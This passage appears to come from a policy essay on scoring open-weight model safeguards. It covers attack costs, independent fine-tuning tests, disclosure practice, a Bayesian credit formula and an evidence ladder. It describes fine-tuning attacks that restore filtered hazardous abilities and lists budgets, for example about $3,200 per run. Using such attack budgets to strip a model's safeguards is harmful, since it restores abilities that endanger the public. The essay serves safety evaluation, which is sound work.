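Cost is probably one reason for the imbalance. UK AISI estimates that one long run on its simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so ten runs with either model cost less than $500. These tests only required using the models, whereas fine-tuning a very large model is much harder because the chips have to hold extra information about every weight being adjusted.

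During pretraining, each saved copy of Reflection AI's Beam and its training state took up 7.7 terabytes, about 15 bytes per parameter. At that ratio, retraining all 2.8 trillion parameters of Kimi K3.1 Pro would need about 43 terabytes of memory, or 150 chips with 288 gigabytes each. At $5 per chip-hour, the chips would cost $750 an hour.

The cost of one attack is still modest. Suppose that K3.1 Pro uses 50 billion parameters for each token, and that each chip performs 4 × 10¹³ useful operations a second, which is slow for a high-end chip. Training on the 305 million tokens used in *Deep Ignorance* would take about four hours and cost about $3,200. Trying 40 settings for each of nine attacks would cost about $1.1 million. Testers could cut this to roughly $40,000 by searching with 1% of the data and then running only the best version of each attack in full, though the best settings for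 a short run may not be the best for a long one. Methods that train a small set of added weights would need less memory. These rough figures leave out staff and hazardous text, which may well cost more than the chips.

Z.ai and Concordia AI argue that the largest models are hard to run and fine-tune, so the risk is concentrated among well-resourced attackers. This is somewhat reassuring, though one of those attackers could still share the modified model. It also means a rater can learn little from a failed attack by a university team with $5,000 about what an attacker with $1 million could do.

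Government institutes are the most plausible testers for these models. They have computing power, they can handle hazardous text legally, and UK AISI staff have already worked on two of the main filtering experiments. But they also have their own interests. An American agency that tests Chinese models, for example, is not neutral, so a rater should ask it for the same details as any other tester.

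For smaller models, shared test suites reduce the work. Hossain and colleagues' software runs a chosen list of attacks from a single script once someone supplies the model's Hugging Face address. But developers can train against a public suite, and a model that survives the attacks in it may still fall to others, so whoever maintains the suite should keep some attacks private.

### Famous models, late results

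Testers tend to choose models that already get attention. CAISI, UK AISI, SaferAI and the security company Irregular all tested GLM-5.2. UK AISI found that it performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks, and CAISI (2026) reached the same conclusion about its hacking ability overall. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* put it in a similar range, though it completed no tasks in two suites of long ones. The agreement is reassuring, but after the first two results, raters would have learned more from a test of a little-known model.

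UK AISI chose its models because they were candidates for the most capable open-weight models at hacking, which is sensible for a government worried about cyberattacks. But a small developer with an excellent biology filter could wait indefinitely for a test. If credit strictly required independent attack results, that developer would score zero, the same as one whose safeguard failed under attack. It would also have to pay for the filter before knowing whether anyone would test it.

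A strong safeguard may also go without credit because failed attacks are hard to publish. Testers can avoid this by announcing the test in advance and promising to publish the results, whatever they are.

Raters could at least write "untested" instead of giving a zero. They could also award provisional credit and choose some models for testing by lottery, much as tax authorities audit a few returns. If a false claim earns credit worth $c$ and the rater tests a share $q$ of the claims, lying doesn't pay on average when the penalty $P$ for a failed test satisfies

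$$P>\frac{1-q}{q}\,c$$

If one claim in five is tested, the penalty has to be more than four times the credit. A rater should reserve the penalty for safeguards that fail within the budget the developer claimed, or it will punish honest developers for stating a limit. Provisional credit means abandoning the strict form of the rule, since the developer earns some credit before anyone has attacked the safeguard.

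Delay is a smaller problem than it first appears. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026, and CAISI completed its assessment on July 8, soon enough for a rating published about twice a year. An attack study would take longer. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, so a two-month study of GLM-5.2 would have finished after the next model was announced. The study would still have been useful, because people can keep running the old weights indefinitely.

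Testing before release avoids the delay and, more importantly, finds problems while a fix can still reach every copy. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. Less famous developers can arrange outside access too. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the technical report on a Swiss open model, says that its developers gave early access to Spiez Lab, part of the Swiss civil protection office, and that Orange Cyberdefense and the Swiss Cyber-Defence Campus tested the model's hacking ability. To produce an attack result, outside testers would need early access to the weights, or at least permission to fine-tune them on the developer's machines. The hosted access that UK AISI and CAISI had to Kimi K3 would not be enough.

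### Does publishing an attack help attackers?

Whether credit should wait depends on how much publishing the attack results would help attackers, which varies by safeguard. The methods for removing refusals are already public, so another paper about them gives attackers little. The hard part of attacking a model trained on filtered data is collecting the right text to retrain it on, so a tester who published that dataset, or the retrained model, would do the hard part for attackers.

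Software researchers usually handle this by telling the company first and publishing after it has fixed the flaw. That works poorly for open weights because the developer can release a better version but can't make anyone install it. Testers should instead publish the budget, the general method and the scores, and keep the data and retrained weights private. A second team can then confirm the result under a confidentiality agreement. The result becomes harder for the public to check, which is a real loss, but a rater who knows that $3,000 of fine-tuning restored the ability doesn't need to know which documents were used.

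### How long should a pass stand?

Once testers have broken a safeguard within its claimed budget, those weights stay broken. A pass, however, gets less informative every year. "This model withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning in 2026" will always be true, but chips get cheaper, someone may publish the text missing from the training data, and coding agents already help unskilled people with the fine-tuning. A budget stated in dollars goes out of date faster than one stated in steps.

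The simplest policy is that a pass lasts until the rater's next edition, or a year at most, and the rater renews it only if someone has rerun the current attacks. Any fixed term is partly arbitrary, so the rater should also suspend a pass early when a new method breaks a similar safeguard. If a new attack restored the missing knowledge in one filtered model, the rater would need to review every other pass for filtering.

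When a pass expires, the rater could leave the developer's old grade alone and publish the model's current status separately. Users want to know how safe the model is now. Developers could fairly object that an expired pass punishes them for other people's progress, since they can't repair a model that is already on thousands of computers, although they knew the release was permanent when they chose it.

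A pass should also apply only to the exact weights tested. Kimi K3.1 Pro had far more post-training than K3, so a pass for K3 would have been no evidence about K3.1 Pro. Carrying a pass over to a new model, as the AI Safety Index seems to have done with some of its fine-tuning entries, would give credit for an untested safeguard.

### Can a developer's own attack count?

Developers are in some ways the best attackers of their own models. They know how they built the safeguard, they have the removed documents, and few outsiders could match the computing budget that OpenAI assumed when it attacked gpt-oss. Excluding developers' own attack studies altogether would discard some of the strongest attacks available and discourage companies from running them.

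A rater can readily accept a developer's report that its own safeguard failed, as gpt-oss's refusals did. The rater should be more cautious when a developer reports that its safeguard survived, because TAR and RepNoise also did well in their developers' tests.

Outside review helps only if the reviewers can affect the attack. Someone who reads a finished study can find a mistake in the analysis but can't know what an untried learning rate would have done. A developer's passing result should therefore count as independent only if outsiders chose some of the attacks, saw the records of every run, including abandoned ones, and repeated the most successful attack themselves. Even then, OpenAI's study wouldn't test its filter, because the attack left out the filtered documents.

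## How can credit be scaled to the evidence?

The evidence-scaled rule gives a developer more credit the more likely its safeguard is to work. A rater can estimate that probability directly or use a ladder that gives fixed points for each kind of evidence.

### The credit formula

A safeguard against deliberate misuse works only if three things are true: the developer did what it says it did, this lowered a dangerous ability, and the reduction survives tampering. If $M$ is the maximum credit, then

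$$\text{credit}=M\times p_{\text{practice}}\times p_{\text{effect}}\times p_{\text{survival}}$$

Each probability assumes that the earlier conditions hold. For example, $p_{\text{survival}}$ is the chance that the reduction survives tampering, given that there was a reduction.

Because the formula multiplies the probabilities, one low probability makes the whole score low. Suppose a developer certainly filtered its data, the filter has a 90% chance of having reduced the ability, and the reduction has a 10% chance of surviving an attack. The developer earns 0.9 out of 10 points. If the rater averaged the three probabilities instead, the developer would earn 6.7, mostly for the parts of the claim that are easiest to support.

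Before estimating anything, the rater has to decide what counts as a reduction in the dangerous ability and how large an attack the reduction must survive. It might require that scores on a test of the ability fall by at least five percentage points and stay that low after fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant text. The rater should apply the same standards to every developer. A rater that also values protection against accidental damage can score it separately by testing with harmless fine-tuning.

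### A worked example

Suppose a developer says it filtered hazardous biology from every stage of training. The rater starts with a base rate, an estimate of how often similar claims turn out to be true. The rater then assigns a 0.7 chance that the filter was substantial, a 0.5 chance that such a filter lowered the ability enough, and a 0.4 chance that the reduction survives. The product is 0.14, so the claim earns 1.4 points out of 10. These numbers are invented, although 0.5 is reasonable given experiments in which filtering sometimes reduced a score to the level of random guessing and sometimes barely changed it.

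The developer then publishes a matched pair in which the filtered model scores much lower. To update its estimate, the rater uses Bayes' rule:

$$\text{new odds}=\text{old odds}\times\frac{\text{chance of this evidence if the claim is true}}{\text{chance of this evidence if the claim is false}}$$

Suppose a developer whose filter worked would publish such a result 80% of the time, and any other developer would do so 20% of the time, through luck, a convenient choice of test or dishonesty. The result then multiplies the odds by four. The rater had put the chance of a real filter with a real effect at 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, or odds of 0.54 to 1. These rise to 2.15 to 1, a probability of 0.68. The matched pair doesn't test survival, so the survival factor stays at 0.4 and the overall probability rises to 0.27.

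Finally, an independent team attacks the model. If the team restores the ability within the budget, the safeguard doesn't work and the credit falls to zero. If the team fails, the rater has to estimate how often a team like this would miss a real weakness. If the answer is 20%, the failed attack multiplies the odds that the safeguard works by 1/0.2 = 5, and the probability rises to 0.65.

| Evidence so far | Probability that the safeguard works | Credit out of 10 |
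|---|---|---|
| Statement only | 0.14 | 1.4 |
| Statement and favourable matched pair | 0.27 | 2.7 |
| Both, and an independent attack that failed | 0.65 | 6.5 |
| Both, and an independent attack that succeeded | 0 | 0 |

The value of a failed attack as evidence depends on who carried it out. If a team with little computing power would miss 60% of real weaknesses, its failed attack would raise the credit only to 3.9.

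The base rate matters just as much. Developers add some defences after pretraining, and outsiders have broken all 12 of those that have been retested. A common way to turn such a record into a probability is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which gives the next defence a 1/14 chance (about 0.07) of holding. O'Brien and colleagues similarly relied on past results when they left TAR out of their experiments.

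Suppose a developer announces a new defence of this kind, and the rater puts the first two factors at 0.9 and 0.8. The overall probability is 0.05. If the better team attacked the defence and failed, the probability would rise to only 0.21. If a second team using different attacks also failed, it would rise to 0.57. The rater should use a higher base rate if the developer can show that its method is unlike the earlier ones, but many developers of broken defences could have claimed the same.

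### A ladder for raters who prefer not to estimate probabilities

| Evidence | What the rater needs to see | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Bare statement | The developer says it followed the practice | 1 |
| Documented method | The stages covered, the method and, for filtering, the amount removed | 2 |
| Published matched pair | Scores for both models on the same test | 3 |
| Outside review | Outsiders inspected the training data or repeated the comparison | 5 |
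| Independent attack | Outsiders tried to undo the safeguard within the set budget and failed | 10 |

These points roughly follow the worked example, except that a failed attack earns 10 instead of 6.5 so that full marks are possible. A stricter rater could give 7 for the first failed attack and keep the other three points for a second team's result. A successful attack within the budget reduces the score to zero, however good the developer's documents are.

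A matched pair that shows no effect shouldn't earn the third point. But the developer should keep its points for documentation, so that it scores no lower than a developer that never measured the effect.

Evidence of the same kind can differ greatly in quality. Medical panels account for this with the GRADE system, which they use to rate evidence when writing treatment guidelines. Randomised trials start with a high rating and observational studies with a low one. The panel then lowers the rating if the studies are probably biased, inconsistent, imprecise, only indirectly relevant, or affected by the tendency to publish favourable results. It can raise the rating of an observational study for a few reasons, such as a very large effect.

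A rater could adjust scores on the ladder in the same way. Moonshot's comparison starts at three points but drops to two because the test was private and perhaps very small. There is also some reason to worry about bias, because in another comparison in the same launch post, Moonshot gave zero to rivals' runs that had looked up the answers online. Maier considers this reasonable but points out that Moonshot applied the rule and its own model benefited. The *Deep Ignorance* models could move up from three points to five, because the effect was large and anyone can download both models in the pair.

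"Outside review" can also mean very different amounts of scrutiny. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels that describe how far people can rely on an audit. At the first level, auditors test a system for a few weeks or months and accept the company's account of how it trained the model, so they couldn't confirm that the company had filtered its data. At the second, they see part of the training data, interview staff and repeat some of the company's tests. This could expose carelessness or a cherry-picked result, but probably not a determined fraud.

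Auditors would get the full training data only at the third level, and the fourth is meant to catch even well-resourced deception. Brundage and colleagues judged in January 2026 that neither level was feasible yet. A rater should therefore ask what the reviewers saw before giving five points for a review.

An assurance level measures confidence in the auditor's conclusion, even when that conclusion is that the safeguards are very poor. The ladder combines this confidence with the conclusion itself, so a rater that uses it should also publish the two separately.

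### What CDP's environmental scores show

CDP, a nonprofit that scores companies on what they disclose about their environmental impact, has used a ladder like this on a much larger scale. CDP (2024) describes four levels, called Disclosure, Awareness, Management and Leadership, which lead to scores from D− to A. A company has to reach a minimum score at each level before earning credit for the next. In 2024, it needed 80% of the available Disclosure points to move to Awareness. Some requirements also act as caps, so a company that misses one can't reach the level concerned, however well it does elsewhere.

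CDP bases these scores on companies' own answers, which it doesn't verify, but it gives companies a reason to pay someone else to check them. It made verification a separate scoring category for climate change in 2024, and under the rules in CDP's *Verification*, a company can't receive an A unless an accredited third party has verified its environmental data. In 2025, CDP gave an A to 899 companies, about 5% of those it scored.

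A rater could copy the cap by giving no more than two points to any developer that leaves out the number of test tasks. But requiring every lower step before the top one would be a mistake, because if competent outsiders can't restore a dangerous ability, the public is safer whether or not the developer described its filter well.

CDP tells companies that their scores reflect the quality and maturity of their disclosure rather than their absolute environmental performance. A safety ladder that gave most of its points for documents would have the same limitation, and readers could easily mistake a well-documented model for a safe one.

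### When does a developer ask for a test?

A scoring rule also affects which developers invite outsiders to attack their models. Suppose a claim earns $P$ points if the safeguard passes, $F$ if it fails, and $U$ if nobody tests it. Arranging a test costs the developer $c$, measured as the number of points it would give up to avoid the expense. If the developer expects to pass with probability $q$, a test is worth $qP+(1-q)F-c$ on average, and staying untested is worth $U$. The developer therefore gains from a test only if

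$$q>\frac{U-F+c}{P-F}$$

With $P=10$, $F=0$, $U=3$ and $c=0$, the threshold is 0.3. A developer that gives itself a 50% chance of passing will ask for a test, and one that gives itself a 20% chance won't. If testing costs the equivalent of one point ($c=1$), the threshold rises to 0.4.

The other two scoring rules are special cases of this formula. The stated-practice rule sets $U=P$, so the threshold is at least 1 and no developer can gain from a test. The attack-result rule sets $U=F$, which reduces the threshold to $c/(P-F)$. If tests are free, that threshold is zero, so even a developer whose safeguard is almost certain to fail has a reason to request a test.

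This is an advantage of the attack-result rule, because more testing produces more knowledge. But testers are scarce, and hopeless cases would take up much of their time. Giving some credit to untested claims keeps developers from submitting the weakest safeguards for testing.

If the rater uses the probability formula, the threshold equals the rater's own estimate of the chance that the attack will fail. In the worked example, the untested claim was worth 2.7 points and a failed attack would have raised it to 6.5, so the threshold is 2.7/6.5, or about 0.42. When tests are free, a developer asks for one only if it is more confident than the rater that the attack will fail, so the request is a good sign.

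Not asking for a test is then a bad sign, for the same reason that silence is when a rater can verify what developers disclose. Suppose developers' chances of passing range evenly from 0 to 1, and the rater keeps lowering $U$, the score for untested claims, to match the average chance of those who stay untested. If testing is no burden, almost every developer ends up asking for it. If the burden is equivalent to losing one point, developers end up asking only when their chance of passing is above 0.2, and untested claims get one point. A rater should apply this reasoning only where tests are readily available, since otherwise a developer may be untested simply because it is on a waiting list.

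### What changes when outsiders test uninvited?

If outsiders will attack the model with probability $u$ when the developer doesn't arrange a test, the threshold becomes

$$q>\frac{U-F+\dfrac{c}{1-u}}{P-F}$$

When a developer gives up no points to invite a test, uninvited testing doesn't change the threshold. When it gives up one point and $u$ is 0.5, the threshold rises from 0.4 to 0.5, because the developer may be tested without giving up the point if it waits.

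Uninvited testing does more to discourage empty claims. With $U=3$ and $F=0$, a developer whose model is certain to fail testing earns three points if nobody tests it. If there is a 50% chance of an uninvited test, the developer's expected score falls to 1.5. If failure also loses it five points, its expected score falls to −1, and it would do better to make no claim.

But penalising every failure would also discourage developers from volunteering for tests. With $F=-5$ and free tests, the threshold for volunteering rises from 0.3 to 0.53. The rater can avoid this by penalising only failures in uninvited tests. Under that rule, if tests are free and the chance of an uninvited test is 50%, every developer that has made a claim does better by volunteering.

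These calculations assume that the uninvited testers attack the safeguard in question, but they may attack a different one. For example, *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) tested the model's refusals, not its data removal. Even for a famous model, the chance that someone will try to restore one particular ability by fine-tuning may be quite low.

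### Four releases under the three rules

The table applies each rule to three real releases and an invented one. The invented release's developer says it used tamper-resistant training but reports no test. The points are illustrative because they depend on estimated probabilities. The standard is a fall of at least five percentage points that remains after fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant text.

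| Release | Stated-practice rule | Attack-result rule | Estimated chances of practice, effect and survival | Evidence-scaled rule, by formula | Evidence-scaled rule, by ladder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 10 | 0 | 0.95, 0.6, 0.2 | 1.1 | 2 |
| gpt-oss | 10 | 0 | 0.95, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.8 | 1 |
| *Deep Ignorance* models | 10 | 0 | 0.99, 0.95, 0.7 | 6.6 | 5 |
| Invented release | 10 | 0 | 0.9, 0.8, 0.07 | 0.5 | 1 |

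K3.1 Pro gets only 0.6 for effect because chance could explain the fall Constantin reports. Its survival estimate is low because Moonshot removed data only from the later stages of training. The effect estimate for gpt-oss is low because OpenAI's own result was discouraging, and the model gets one point on the ladder because OpenAI published so little about its filter.

The *Deep Ignorance* models have strong evidence for all three factors, but the researchers who built them also ran the attacks. The models therefore get 0.7 for survival and zero under the attack-result rule. A rater that accepted the researchers' own attacks would give the models 10.

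Unlike the two simpler rules, the evidence-scaled rule separates these four releases, but only part of its ranking is reliable. The *Deep Ignorance* models would stay ahead of K3.1 Pro unless the chance that their filtering's effect survives fell below about 0.12. They would stay ahead even if Moonshot's filter had certainly worked and its effect had a 50% chance of surviving, which would give K3.1 Pro 4.8 points. They would fall behind only if the rater was much too generous to one release or somewhat wrong about both.

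Small changes in the estimates would reorder the other three. If the chance that OpenAI's filtering had an effect were 0.35 instead of 0.2, gpt-oss would score 1.3 and overtake K3.1 Pro. The record of 12 failed defences is compatible with a true survival rate as high as 22%, which would raise the invented release's score to 1.6 and put it ahead of the other two. A rater should therefore report the three as tied.

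Changing the standard has a larger effect on the scores. If the rater required a fall of 15 percentage points, K3.1 Pro would get almost no credit, because Moonshot itself measured a smaller fall. If the safeguard had to withstand an attacker with suitable data and several thousand dollars, even the *Deep Ignorance* models would probably score close to zero, since repeating the attack they withstood costs less than $200. That standard would imply that no known safeguard is good enough, which may be true but gives developers little reason to choose a better safeguard over a worse one.

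The scores measure confidence in a safeguard, not how dangerous the whole model is. The *Deep Ignorance* models score highest partly because researchers built them to be tested.

### Are the numbers too precise, or too easy to bend?

A score of 1.4 looks more exact than it is. In the worked example, lowering all three starting probabilities by 0.1 would cut the credit to 0.7, and raising them by 0.1 would increase it to 2.4. A rater should therefore publish whole points or broad bands, along with the range that reasonable estimates would give. A letter grade wouldn't remove the uncertainty, because the rater would still have to make similar judgements, but without writing them down.

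A rater could also choose probabilities to produce the score it wanted. This is a serious objection, but reviewers for the Future of Life Institute already have this freedom. With the formula, if one reviewer put the probability of survival at 0.1 and another put it at 0.5, both could be asked for their evidence.

The rater can limit its discretion by publishing its standards and base rates before it collects the evidence. Several people should then make separate estimates, and the rater should publish the median and the spread. CDP publishes its full scoring method but reserves the right to move the thresholds between levels until it releases the scores. Reserving that right is riskier when a rating covers nine companies instead of thousands, because a small change could decide a particular developer's grade.

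Developers should also be able to appeal their scores. CDP's scoring oversight team reviews appeals independently and may re-examine the whole response, so a company with weak answers elsewhere has a reason not to appeal over a trivial point.

### Does the ladder favour rich developers?

Evidence near the top of the scale is expensive. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that an audit at their first level would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and one at their second level $1 million or more. These audits cover much more than a data filter, and attacking a single safeguard to test it should cost far less, but even $40,000 of computing is a lot for a small laboratory.

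Under the incentive formula with $P=10$, $F=0$ and $U=3$, a large company for which a test costs the equivalent of 0.1 points will ask for one if its chance of passing is above 0.31. For a small developer, the same bill might be equivalent to four points, which raises the threshold to 0.7. Some good safeguards would then go untested because their developers couldn't afford the test.

The best remedy is for someone else, such as a rater or a foundation, to fund attack tests for small developers, which would also make the testers more independent. Brundage and colleagues want auditors' income to depend less on the companies they audit, and at their third level they require the money to come from elsewhere. The two lowest steps of the ladder cost little because they require only a written account.

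CDP gives small and medium-sized companies a simpler questionnaire. From 2026 they can earn a separate A for climate change, which CDP says is not equivalent to the full A. A safety rater could likewise publish a separate grade for effort. It shouldn't give developers extra safety points for being small, because a company's size doesn't make its model less dangerous.

### How could developers game it?

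A developer could earn more credit without making its model safer. It might train a matched pair of tiny models, choose a test on which the filter happens to look good, or hire a reviewer known to be agreeable. Suppose a filter has no effect and the developer runs five independent tests, each with a 5% chance of showing a significant reduction by luck. There is a 23% chance that at least one test shows a significant reduction, and the developer could publish that result and leave out the others.

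Raters can make selective reporting harder by asking developers to name the test and the models before running the comparison, and to report every result. A comparison of two small models should earn fewer points than a comparison of two full-size models. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors choose their own measures instead of accepting the company's. They also recommend standard terms to prevent companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. They worry that auditing could otherwise become a "checkbox exercise".

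It would be better to keep the ladder's steps and their points fixed and change the private tests and attacks, which developers would otherwise learn to pass. Revising the ladder regularly, as CDP does with its scoring method each year, would make it hard to tell whether a developer has improved. The Future of Life Institute keeps its indicators largely stable between editions for this reason.
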